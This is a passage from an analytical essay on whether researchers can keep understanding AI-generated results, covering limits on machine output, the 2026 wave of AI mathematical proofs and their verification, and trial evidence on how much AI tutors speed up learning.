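These projections depend on how many results the extra AI effort yields, and there are several reasons to expect far fewer than the growth in computing suggests.

New ideas have been taking more research effort to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and that research productivity across the US economy halves about every 13 years. If AI systems use up the easier ideas faster than people did, they should also reach the harder ones sooner.

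Bloom and colleagues measured what research achieved, such as denser chips and higher crop yields, not how many results it produced. Their finding is therefore clearer evidence of a limit on progress than of a limit on output. Ten minor theorems may advance mathematics less than one major theorem and still take longer to study. The objection is stronger if people only need to keep up with important results, since those would multiply more slowly.

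MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect progress to grow much more slowly than effort. They forecast that AI will drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, roughly ten times the historical pace. They compare this to people living through a century of normal change while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If output jumped 10-fold and stayed there, the share researchers understood would drop to 10 percent. It would then grow by 4 percent a year, along with the number of researchers, and return to 100 percent after about 59 years.

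In many fields, experiments also limit output. Ding (2026) argues in *Scaling Science* that as AI makes hypotheses easier to generate, testing them becomes the main obstacle. For example, software can design new proteins in bulk and predict which will work. But the predictions are unreliable for the flexible parts of antibodies, because researchers have measured too few of them, and one study found many false positives among the designs that a leading predictor rated as likely to work. Laboratories still have to make and test the molecules. Where every result needs an experiment, output cannot grow faster than the number of experiments.

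Automation can speed up some experiments. Ding describes one team that measured the stability of about 776,000 proteins under consistent conditions, and "self-driving" laboratories where software chooses each experiment and machines carry it out. Other steps are harder to speed up, such as a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that by 2030 the physical parts of research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the same split, with mathematics, computer science and computational biology speeding up most, and particle physics and drug development least.

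Another limit is that AI systems improve fastest at work that is easy to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between such work and open-ended tasks. They asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They conclude that agents cannot yet do such research, but expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test regularly.

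This limit slows machine output much more in some fields than in others. A computer can check a formal proof without human help, so machine output can grow fastest in mathematics. In history or economic theory, someone still has to judge whether an argument is any good, which slows output. People in those fields might keep up because machines produce few results that anyone would accept.

AI systems also repeat themselves and one another. Copies of one model share the same training, so a hundred copies working on the same problem may find the same solution. Ding notes that laboratories also repeat failed experiments because researchers seldom publish them. Repetition lowers the number of new results, but a constant rate of repetition doesn't change how fast that number grows. If nine results in ten were duplicates, the number of new results would be a tenth as large. Annual growth of 25-fold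 would make up the difference in less than nine months, and 1.5-fold growth would do so in under six years.

Hardware and efficiency cannot improve at these rates forever, either. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as electricity supply, and that algorithms might improve another 1,000-fold. If both happened over a decade, effective training compute would grow about 5-fold a year, half the recent rate or less.

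### What the paper counts show

If output had been growing 25-fold a year for long, the number of scientific papers should show some sign of it. In *The Strain on Scientific Publishing* (2024), Mark Hanson and colleagues found that two large databases recorded about 47 percent more articles in 2022 than in 2016. The number of articles grew 6.6 percent a year, faster than the number of researchers, and almost all of that growth came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

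Language models have since helped individual scientists produce more papers. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues looked for signs of AI-written text in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Scientists who seemed to use language models posted about a third more papers on a large site for physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50 percent more on sites for biology and social science. In those papers, complex writing went with weaker research, the reverse of the usual pattern.

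A scientist who writes a third more papers with a chatbot's help still usually understands them, so this growth doesn't lower the share of research that people understand, as machine output could. But AI's contribution is changing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. In August, 6 percent credited AI with a substantial part of the research. Some of the increase may be because authors became more willing to disclose AI use. In biology, 17 percent of preprints acknowledged using language models.

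None of these figures comes near 4-fold growth, let alone 25-fold. They may miss much of what machines produce, because a paper normally needs a person willing to put their name to it. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once in October 2026, the release added more to machine output than to the number of papers by human authors. Paper counts are therefore weak evidence about machine output, though they are good evidence that human-led science hasn't grown explosively.

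### How slow output growth would have to be

If the number of researchers grows 4 percent a year and the hours needed to understand each result stay fixed, the share of results they understand will fall whenever output grows by more than 4 percent a year. AI effort is growing 25-fold a year, so preventing a fall would require that increase to yield no more than 4 percent extra results. Harder ideas and slow experiments could plausibly limit output growth to 2-fold a year, but the share would still fall to 14 percent in three years.

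Experts in some fields may have time to spare at first. If they could study ten times as many results as now appear, they could keep studying every new result for about six years at 1.5-fold annual growth, 20 months at 4-fold growth and nine months at 25-fold growth.

Better teaching raises the threshold. If every ten years it halved the hours needed to understand a result, output could grow about 11 percent a year without lowering the share of results that people understand. Teaching could not keep up with much faster growth for long. Suppose a result takes 100 hours to understand today and people are to go on understanding all of them. If output grew 1.5-fold a year, after three years they would have 33 hours for each result. With 4-fold annual growth they would have an hour and 45 minutes, less than it takes to read a 60-page paper once, and with 25-fold growth they would have 26 seconds.

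The argument is therefore most likely to fail in fields where each result depends on something slow, such as a clinical trial. It is strongest in mathematics, where machines need no laboratory and a computer can check the proofs.

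## What happened when mathematics received hundreds of machine proofs at once?

In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics at an unprecedented rate. People's response to the proofs is the best evidence so far on whether they can keep up with machine output. In August, shortly before the largest releases, Tao forecast how large numbers of machine proofs would affect the field.

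### Tao's forecast

Tao starts from the simplest goal a mathematician might have, to solve as many open problems as possible, and keeps adding whatever that goal leaves out. The result is a pipeline with five stages:

1. **Proof generation:** a person or an AI system finds a proof.
2. **Verification:** a person or a computer confirms that the proof is correct.
3. **Exposition:** someone writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
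4. **Community acceptance:** referees and other specialists digest the result and begin to use it in their own work.
5. **Canonical theory:** the result enters the textbooks, connected to its neighbours and with the right proof in place of the first one.

Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable, since many applications become possible only after people have fully digested a theory. AI models also learned their mathematics from theories that people had already fully digested.

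When proofs were scarce, the later stages of the pipeline could mostly cope, although referees were already under strain before AI. Once proofs are abundant, Tao expects "proof indigestion" at every stage. Machine proofs accumulate faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably. Well-written papers overwhelm volunteer referees, and published proofs become too numerous to work into textbooks.

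Tao cited the First Proof project, whose results made a flood of machine proofs seem likely. The project gave four AI systems ten research-level problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Expert referees accepted at least one solution to seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Tao also warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that nobody could explain, and such a proof appeared three months later.

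### From a counterexample to a 166-page proof

The first big result of the summer was easy to check. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. The conjecture concerns functions that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. It held that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo the first. A single function that meets the condition but sends two different inputs to the same output is enough to refute it, and anyone who can do the algebra can check such an example. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, published the same month, that the example was extremely quick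 to verify, though brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

Two results about fluids followed in September, within twelve hours of each other. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can blow up, meaning that its velocity becomes infinite in finite time.

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Jacobian announcement, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved blowup for several related equations for fluids pushed by a smooth external force. Much of their argument came from AI, and Tao (2026) reports that they had spent weeks reworking it into an acceptable form and that Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas over the phone. Tao published a written explanation that same night, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (2026).

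The call lasted half an hour, according to Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). In favourable conditions, one person can pass on the gist of a long proof that quickly. Here, Buckmaster understood the argument, and Tao was already an expert on such equations. The strategy was also familiar, since Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed it with pencil and paper. They repeatedly add small, rapid ripples to a flow, and the slower parts of the flow amplify each set of ripples until it dominates.

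On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves. Gamburd reports that about 10,000 AI agents produced it in 88 hours, as a 166-page text with 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote soon afterwards, nobody had publicly said they had read it in full. Reading the 166 pages once at ordinary speed would take less than six hours, so reading speed cannot explain why nobody had reported finishing it.

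The Lean code also established less than it seemed to. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Someone who worked through all 166 pages would therefore be studying an argument the computer had not checked.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the release in its first four days. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. It claimed to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27 percent.

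One 199-page paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros still in question all lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin slivers at the strip's edges, which narrow higher up. The new paper excludes them from a quarter of the strip, an eighth on each side, a result called the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". Another paper, 62 pages long, proves that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so a reader has to study three papers to understand it.

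The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In the earlier example, a reader with 40 techniques to learn needed 95 hours for one paper. At that rate, studying a result would take about 30 times as long as the model spent finding it.

Leech and colleagues report that about 42 percent of the papers came with a complete Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share of results at about a third. Within days, three papers were withdrawn and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error.

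OpenAI conceded that future papers would need better citations, exposition and presentation, and promised to fund workshops on understanding major AI results. Three weeks later it announced three more results, including a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long some hard computing problems must take to solve. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reports that this time OpenAI had already handed the work to expert "shepherds" to complete.

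### How much of it had people understood by December?

No one seems to have made a full count of the October results that people have read, explained or built on. The public examples cover only a small part of the release.

Some specialists recognised ideas almost at once. Roman Sauer's favourite technique replaces a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding it in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". This took Sauer at most three days, but Sauer had helped to develop the technique. The number theorist Frank Calegari published a brief digest of some results two days after the release. By 10 October, at least one paper from outside the release had followed up the quasi-Riemann result, and someone had independently rerun the result's Lean check.

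Others could not understand the papers. Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted by the mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026), described a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

Verification was incomplete too. Torres reports that on 12 November Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proof at Imperial College London, said nobody had yet run the full set of recommended tests on many of the October results. On 30 November, Pagel (2026) judged in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that few people, if any, fully understood the hundreds of results OpenAI had released that year.

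The release may still have been small enough for the profession to study. At 95 hours a paper, reading all 722 once would take about 68,600 hours, or a year's study time for 137 specialists with 500 hours each. The world has far more mathematicians than that, but each paper needs readers from its own small field, who have other work to do, and two months is a short time to study even a paper written by a person. If output quadrupled every year, studying the papers released three years later would take nearly 8,800 specialists a year. The October release is therefore better evidence of a delay than of a permanent fall in the share of papers that mathematicians understand.

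### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude over months of guided work. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. There was no readable version, because it would have been over 250,000 pages long.

The Lean community verified it in a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, describes four checks:

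- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The hypothesis was thus verified almost immediately, but people had barely begun to understand the proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranked three results announced that day by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a readable proof of blowup in an ideal fluid with no external force, by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu. Next came a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, whose proof had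 a clear strategy but still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last. At first look, it seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of deep connections between number theory and other fields. Tao expected digestion to take some time, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask the human author for help. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years.

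On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, doubts that the proof will succeed but puts little weight on those reports, since ChatGPT often describes easily fixed errors as serious.

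Conrad spent months reading, which shows that the length of a difficult text is a poor guide to how long it takes to study. The table assumes 500 words a page and a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

| Proof | Pages | Hours to read once |
|---|---|---|
| Equations with solutions in fractions | 62 | 2 |
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | 166 | 6 |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 199 | 7 |
| Masullo's draft | 940 | 33 |
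| Riemann hypothesis, if written out | over 250,000 | over 8,600 |

Most of these proofs would each take a working week or less to read once, but someone with 500 hours a year would need more than 17 years to read the Riemann proof once, before practising any new technique. A hundred specialists could divide the pages and finish in under 90 hours each, but none of them would have followed the whole argument. In practice, mathematicians will look for the main ideas and try to build a shorter proof from them.

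### Where the backlog formed

The Riemann proof was one of many. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to early December. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. Using Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, Pagel counted 13 claimed solutions in 2026, all with AI, compared with about three a year since 2015.

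Output grew about fourfold in a year by Pagel's count, and much more by djbinder's. Neither count shows that such growth will last. The supply of famous open problems is limited, and solving 32 of the top 100 leaves only 68. AI systems could continue with less famous problems or pose new ones, but fewer people would want to study the solutions.

Some kinds of results take longer to understand than others. People can often check a counterexample with a short calculation, as in the Jacobian case, while a general proof may run to hundreds of pages. Only 21 percent of the October results were counterexamples, by Leech and colleagues' count. If most of them had been, people might keep up for longer. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the previous decade.

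Tao was right that unverified proofs would accumulate, but machines are also getting faster at checking them. In early September Anthropic announced that its agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. By 9 November they could do it in 30 hours, Quanta Magazine reports. Around the same time the start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spanning tens of thousands of pages that no person had fully understood, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Another formal proof settled the status of Harald Helfgott's 500-page argument about sums of three primes, first announced in 2013.

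The classification also shows that human mathematics did not always meet the standard that at least one person understand each result. But many people understood parts of the classification proof and could question one another about them, whereas mathematicians must first find out what the parts of the Riemann proof are.

If verification keeps getting easier, exposition and community acceptance will delay more of the results. It is too early to test Tao's forecast about textbooks, since even results proved by humans take years to reach them.

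### Theorems or understanding?

How much the backlog matters depends partly on what mathematics is for. The topologist William Thurston held that its product is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with that line and gives an example from Bessis's own experience. One of his favourite theorems was easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it simple to state. Other mathematicians adopted those definitions, which appeared in a 700-page book on the subject. By Thurston's standard, a correct proof that nobody can explain adds very little to mathematics.

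A machine proof might even hinder further mathematical work. Bessis once announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk but never wrote out the proof, and came to think that claiming the result had removed anyone else's reason to write one. Tao (2026) raised a similar worry about the Navier–Stokes problem on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement. The problem has little direct use in engineering or weather forecasting, and much of its value lay in the ideas people would develop while trying to solve it. A solution generated mainly by AI could spoil it as a source of further advances.

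In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes rewarding a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the way universities have rewarded proofs of open problems. Mathematicians would then have a reason to digest a result that a machine had proved first.

Theorems can be valuable before anyone understands their proofs. Pagel notes that mathematicians have spent a century proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Once the hypothesis was verified, they could drop that condition without knowing why the hypothesis holds. But almost nobody had doubted it, since computers had confirmed the first 12 trillion relevant cases. Pagel expects the proof to contain new connections between branches of mathematics, but nobody yet knows what they are. Most of what mathematicians can still gain from the proof probably depends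 on understanding it.

Mathematicians also disagree about whether to publish proofs like this. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof without fully understanding it. In August Tao had proposed a similar rule, that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Calegari argues that Conrad's complaint belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that nobody would have gained if Alpöge had thrown the proof away. With the proof public, Calegari writes, "the work on RH can begin". Calegari has the stronger case for a result this important, but Tao's rule makes more sense for the thousands of minor proofs that would otherwise take up referees' time.

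Some of the year's events support the hope that people will understand machine proofs within weeks. Tao explained the Jacobian counterexample in the month it appeared. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu had a readable proof of their stronger fluid result about ten weeks after the September announcements. These were favourable cases, though. The counterexample was short, and the fluid results came from mathematicians who had worked closely with AI along a route that people had already mapped. Most of the October papers had no human author who could explain them, and most came from a single prompt, as Torres notes.

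AI systems might instead do the explaining, and Tao expects their exposition to improve considerably. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 October problems would find many new uses for them, some practical. Aaronson takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are content to have AI models understand and apply the ideas too.

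Gamburd doubts that models will write readable proofs by default. Training with a proof checker such as Lean rewards a model for being correct, not for writing arguments people can follow. A company could also reward clarity, but readers would have to judge it, which is slower and more expensive than running Lean. Gamburd's objection is about how companies train models today, and would not apply to a model that explained its proofs perfectly.

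For the same reason, the events of 2026 test only part of the argument that people cannot keep up. They confirm that machine output can jump far faster than the number of specialists can grow. They are weaker evidence of the minimum time needed to understand a result, because many readers struggled with bad writing as well as hard mathematics. The half-hour phone call suggests that an excellent explainer could save specialists a lot of time, at least when they want only the main ideas.

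### Fields without proof checkers

Mathematics suits machines unusually well because, as Gamburd points out, its whole record is in text and a computer can judge a formal proof at almost no cost. But Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *From Solvers to Research* that a Lean check does not establish whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, or whether the result is new or important. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because experts had vetted its formal statement years before any proof. For an obscure problem, someone who knows the field still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

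In most other sciences, the backlog would form at an earlier stage, because machine proposals have to wait for experiments. Researchers would have to understand some of the proposals to decide which to test, whereas mathematicians can wait until Lean has confirmed a proof before trying to understand it.

Mathematicians can also take their time. A proved theorem stays proved, as djbinder notes, so a proof is no less certain if nobody reads it for ten years. Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of the October results. By contrast, a medical finding may affect patients as soon as doctors act on it, and a finding about a fast-changing economy may be out of date before anyone has studied it. Mathematicians' experience is most relevant to other work that computers can check easily, such as designing faster algorithms. It is a poor guide to the harm a backlog would do in fields where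 people have to act on results before they understand them.

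## How much can AI tutors speed up learning?

Trials of AI tutors provide more direct evidence of how much time a good explainer would save than mathematicians' struggles with machine proofs do, although most of the trials tested students learning established material. If a tutor lets people learn k times as fast, the hours needed per result fall from c to c/k, and people can understand k times as many results in a year. Few trials measure k, and most report an effect size instead.

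### Effect size and speed

An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out individual scores are. If students with a tutor average 75 points, students without one average 70, and the standard deviation is 10 points, the effect size is 0.5. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 69th percentile.

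The same effect size can represent very different amounts of learning time, depending on the student's age. In *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024), Paul von Hippel of the University of Texas at Austin estimates that children take more than a year to gain two standard deviations in early elementary school, and about five years in middle and high school. At those rates, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations would take a young child a little over two months of school and a teenager about 11 months.

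Effect sizes also leave out how long the tutoring took. A student who scores higher after studying for twice as many hours may not have learned any faster. To measure k, researchers would have to time students with and without the tutor until they reached the same standard, then divide the hours needed without the tutor by the hours needed with it.

### Bloom's two sigma

The best-known claim about tutoring comes from the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who wrote in 1984 that one-to-one tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations, or "two sigma", enough to take an average student to the 98th percentile. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, called a 2023 talk promoting its AI tutor "The Two Sigma Solution".

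Bloom relied on experiments by two doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, in which children studied probability or map-making for three weeks. Von Hippel found the experiments well designed, but tutoring was only part of what they tested. Tutored children who did badly on a quiz also received corrections and took a second quiz, partly because of which they got about an hour more instruction a week. Another group had the quizzes and corrections after ordinary lessons, without a tutor, and gained 1.1 standard deviations, which leaves about 0.9 of the tutored group's 2 standard deviations for the tutoring.

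The tests also covered only what the children had just studied. A 1982 review found that tutoring raised scores by an average of 0.84 standard deviations on narrow tests like these, but by 0.27 on broader standardised ones.

Later reviews also found smaller effects than Bloom's. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review found an effect of 0.79 standard deviations for human tutoring and 0.76 for software that guides students through each step of a problem. In 2020, Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations for human tutoring, and none of the 96 studies they reviewed reached Bloom's two standard deviations.

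### What trials of AI tutors have found

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a Harvard trial that did record time. In the trial, 194 undergraduates each took one physics lesson from a custom AI tutor and another in a class built around active exercises. They learned more from the AI tutor, by 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations according to the website Live in the Future. They spent a median of 49 minutes on the AI lesson, compared with 60 in class, according to Liang's summary, *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*.

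Dividing 60 by 49 gives a speed-up of about 1.2. The true figure is probably higher, because the students also learned more in those 49 minutes, but nobody timed how long the class would have needed to learn as much. Kelly Miller, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the course was already "very, very well taught", so bad teaching doesn't explain the difference.

Other trials gave everyone the same amount of time. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school. Between two tests, each person spent an hour with an AI tutor, with an expert human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. The AI tutors raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, or roughly two extra correct answers out of 27. People learned as much in an hour with a human tutor,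 within the study's margin. One AI tutor matched the human tutors at 7 cents a session, about a thousandth of the roughly $75 an hour that a human tutor costs.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, with 7,200 students in 55 classes, 25 of them at graduate level. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as coaching agents and simulated clients, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would use them first. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.32 standard deviations, or 0.26 when every class counted equally. The researchers found no change in students' engagement, but their measures missed much of the studying that students did outside class. The trial was too small to estimate the effect on graduate classes separately.

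*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week programme in Nigeria in which secondary-school students learned English with a chatbot. Their scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations in English and by 0.31 on a test that also covered AI and digital skills. The World Bank notes that the sessions took place after school, so part of the gain may have come from extra hours of study.

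Extra time is also a problem in *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026), which taught 400 adults to turn word problems about fences into equations. When participants made a mistake, some received an explanation and others talked with an AI tutor that asked guiding questions until they found the answer. The group that got questions scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on similar problems, but spent 13.3 minutes on the session instead of about 7. The explanation group could have used the extra 6 minutes to practise, so the experiment doesn't show that the questioning tutor was faster.

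In the same experiment, Asher and colleagues found no sign that explanations tailored to a person's mistake worked better than a standard explanation, or that either worked reliably better than just showing the correct answer. The people who improved most were those who had to correct their own mistakes. These results suggest that even perfect explanations might help less than one would expect, though the participants were beginners, and experts may get more out of an explanation.

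Some AI help reduces learning by removing the work that learning requires. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students one of two versions of GPT-4 for mathematics practice, or no AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice but 17 percent worse once they had to work alone. A version with safeguards, which gave hints, raised practice scores by 127 percent and largely prevented the later harm, but its users learned no more than students who practised with a textbook and notes.

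Professionals can also learn less when they use AI. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without AI help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with AI help scored 17 percent lower on a later test taken without it and didn't finish the task significantly faster. Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

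Students may also ignore a tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy's AI tutor for two years. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as when students do the same exercises without AI. Students messaged the tutor in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Researchers who badly want to understand a theorem would presumably ask more questions.

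The evidence is much thinner for advanced learners. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* combines three trials with 281 medical students, none of whom had operated before. In one trial an AI tutor and a human expert taught about equally well, and in another the AI taught better. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, found especially little evidence on whether students remember what an AI tutor taught them or can apply it to new kinds of problems. None of these trials tested researchers trying to understand a new result.

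### Years of experience in 16 weeks

The most impressive case of faster learning is the "Digital Tutor", which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built before chatbots to train new Navy recruits as computer technicians. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) compared 12 recruits who had spent 16 weeks with the tutor to 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience. Over two and a half days of troubleshooting, the tutor's graduates solved about twice as many problems as the experienced technicians. The effect size was 4.19, more than double Bloom's.

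The tutor gave recruits one instructive fault after another, whereas the technicians had spent their 9.6 years working at sea, where they had other duties and difficult faults were rare. So although 9.6 years is 31 times as long as 16 weeks, the comparison doesn't show that the tutor made learning 31 times as fast. Fletcher and Morrison describe a similar Air Force program, Sherlock, in which 20 to 25 hours of training improved technicians' diagnosis of rare faults about as much as four years on the job. A tutor couldn't save a mathematician time in this way, because a mathematician with a proof to study doesn't have to wait years for the next instructive problem.

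The classroom course is a better comparison. Its graduates trained for 2.2 times as long and still knew far less, so the tutor more than doubled the speed of learning. Much of this gain may come from the tutoring method and the choice of problems, because an earlier group taught almost entirely by human experts did about as well on a knowledge test as the recruits who used the finished software.

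The groups were small, and Fletcher and Morrison acknowledge that people may question how well they were matched. But after 18 weeks of training in a later version of the course, all but one of the military veterans who looked for a computing job found one within six months. Their median salary was $73,000, typical of someone with three to five years' experience.

The Digital Tutor was expensive to build and covered one occupation. About half its development money went on finding expert tutors and having them teach the whole course so that programmers could copy their methods. Fletcher and Morrison cite an estimate that bringing someone to the same standard through classroom training and years of work would cost about 62 percent more. In security, where the developers could find no suitable tutor to copy, recruits taught by the Digital Tutor did no better than classroom graduates and somewhat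 worse than experienced technicians. Developers could not have built such a tutor for a proof that no human expert understood. A perfect explainer would not need an expert to copy, because it would understand the proof itself.

### A plausible range

| Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Khan Academy with its AI tutor, against the same exercises without AI | about 1 |
| Harvard's AI physics tutor, against a class | more than 1.2 |
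| Software that lets students set their own pace, against ordinary instruction | up to 1.5 |
| Digital Tutor, against a classroom course | more than 2.2 |
| Digital Tutor, against years of work at sea | more than 31, but mostly not study time |

The first figure is based on the assumption that similar gains in similar practice time mean similar learning speed. The third figure comes from earlier research, cited by Fletcher and Morrison, in which self-pacing cut learning time by up to one-third.

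These comparisons suggest that a good tutor makes learning 1 to 2.5 times as fast, at least for beginners studying established material. Nobody has measured the speed-up for research. It could be smaller, because experts already know how to study and need less guidance, or larger, because the alternative to a tutor may be an unintelligible machine proof instead of a well-taught class. Experts can sometimes learn the gist of a result very quickly, as Tao did in the half-hour phone call with Buckmaster. A tenfold speed-up for full understanding is therefore conceivable, but far beyond what the trials support.

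### How much time a faster learner gains

Suppose, as in the earlier projections, that people can just understand every new result today, that the number of researchers grows 4 percent a year and that machine output grows by a factor of g. A tutor that makes learning k times as fast multiplies the share they can understand by k, up to a maximum of 1:

$$S_t = \min\left(1,\ k\left(\frac{1.04}{g}\right)^t\right)$$

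People keep up until the second term falls to 1. Solving for t gives the delay that the tutor buys:

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln(g/1.04)}$$

For example, if learning becomes twice as fast and output grows 4-fold a year, the delay is 0.69 ÷ 1.35, or about half a year.

| Speed-up | Output grows 1.5× a year | 4× a year | 25× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 6 months | 7 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 2× | 1.9 years | 6 months | 11 weeks |
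| 10× | 6.3 years | 1.7 years | under 9 months |
| 31× | 9.4 years | 2.5 years | 13 months |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the speed-up, so each doubling of learning speed lengthens it by the same amount, and a 100-fold speed-up gives only twice the delay of a 10-fold one. If the share has already fallen below 1 when the tutor arrives, it jumps and then declines as before, reaching each lower level later by the length of the delay.

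Tutors could also increase the number of researchers by shortening their training. If a doctorate took three years instead of six, people could start work three years earlier, which might enlarge the workforce by 10 to 20 percent. If machine output grew 4-fold a year, the larger workforce could keep up with it for another four to seven weeks. Helping specialists learn a neighbouring field might matter more where only a few dozen people can study a result, although they would have less time for their own field.

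### Could tutors keep improving?

To prevent the decline altogether, tutors would have to make learning faster by a factor of g/1.04 every year. That factor is 1.44 if output grows 1.5-fold a year, nearly 4 if it grows 4-fold, and 24 if it grows 25-fold.

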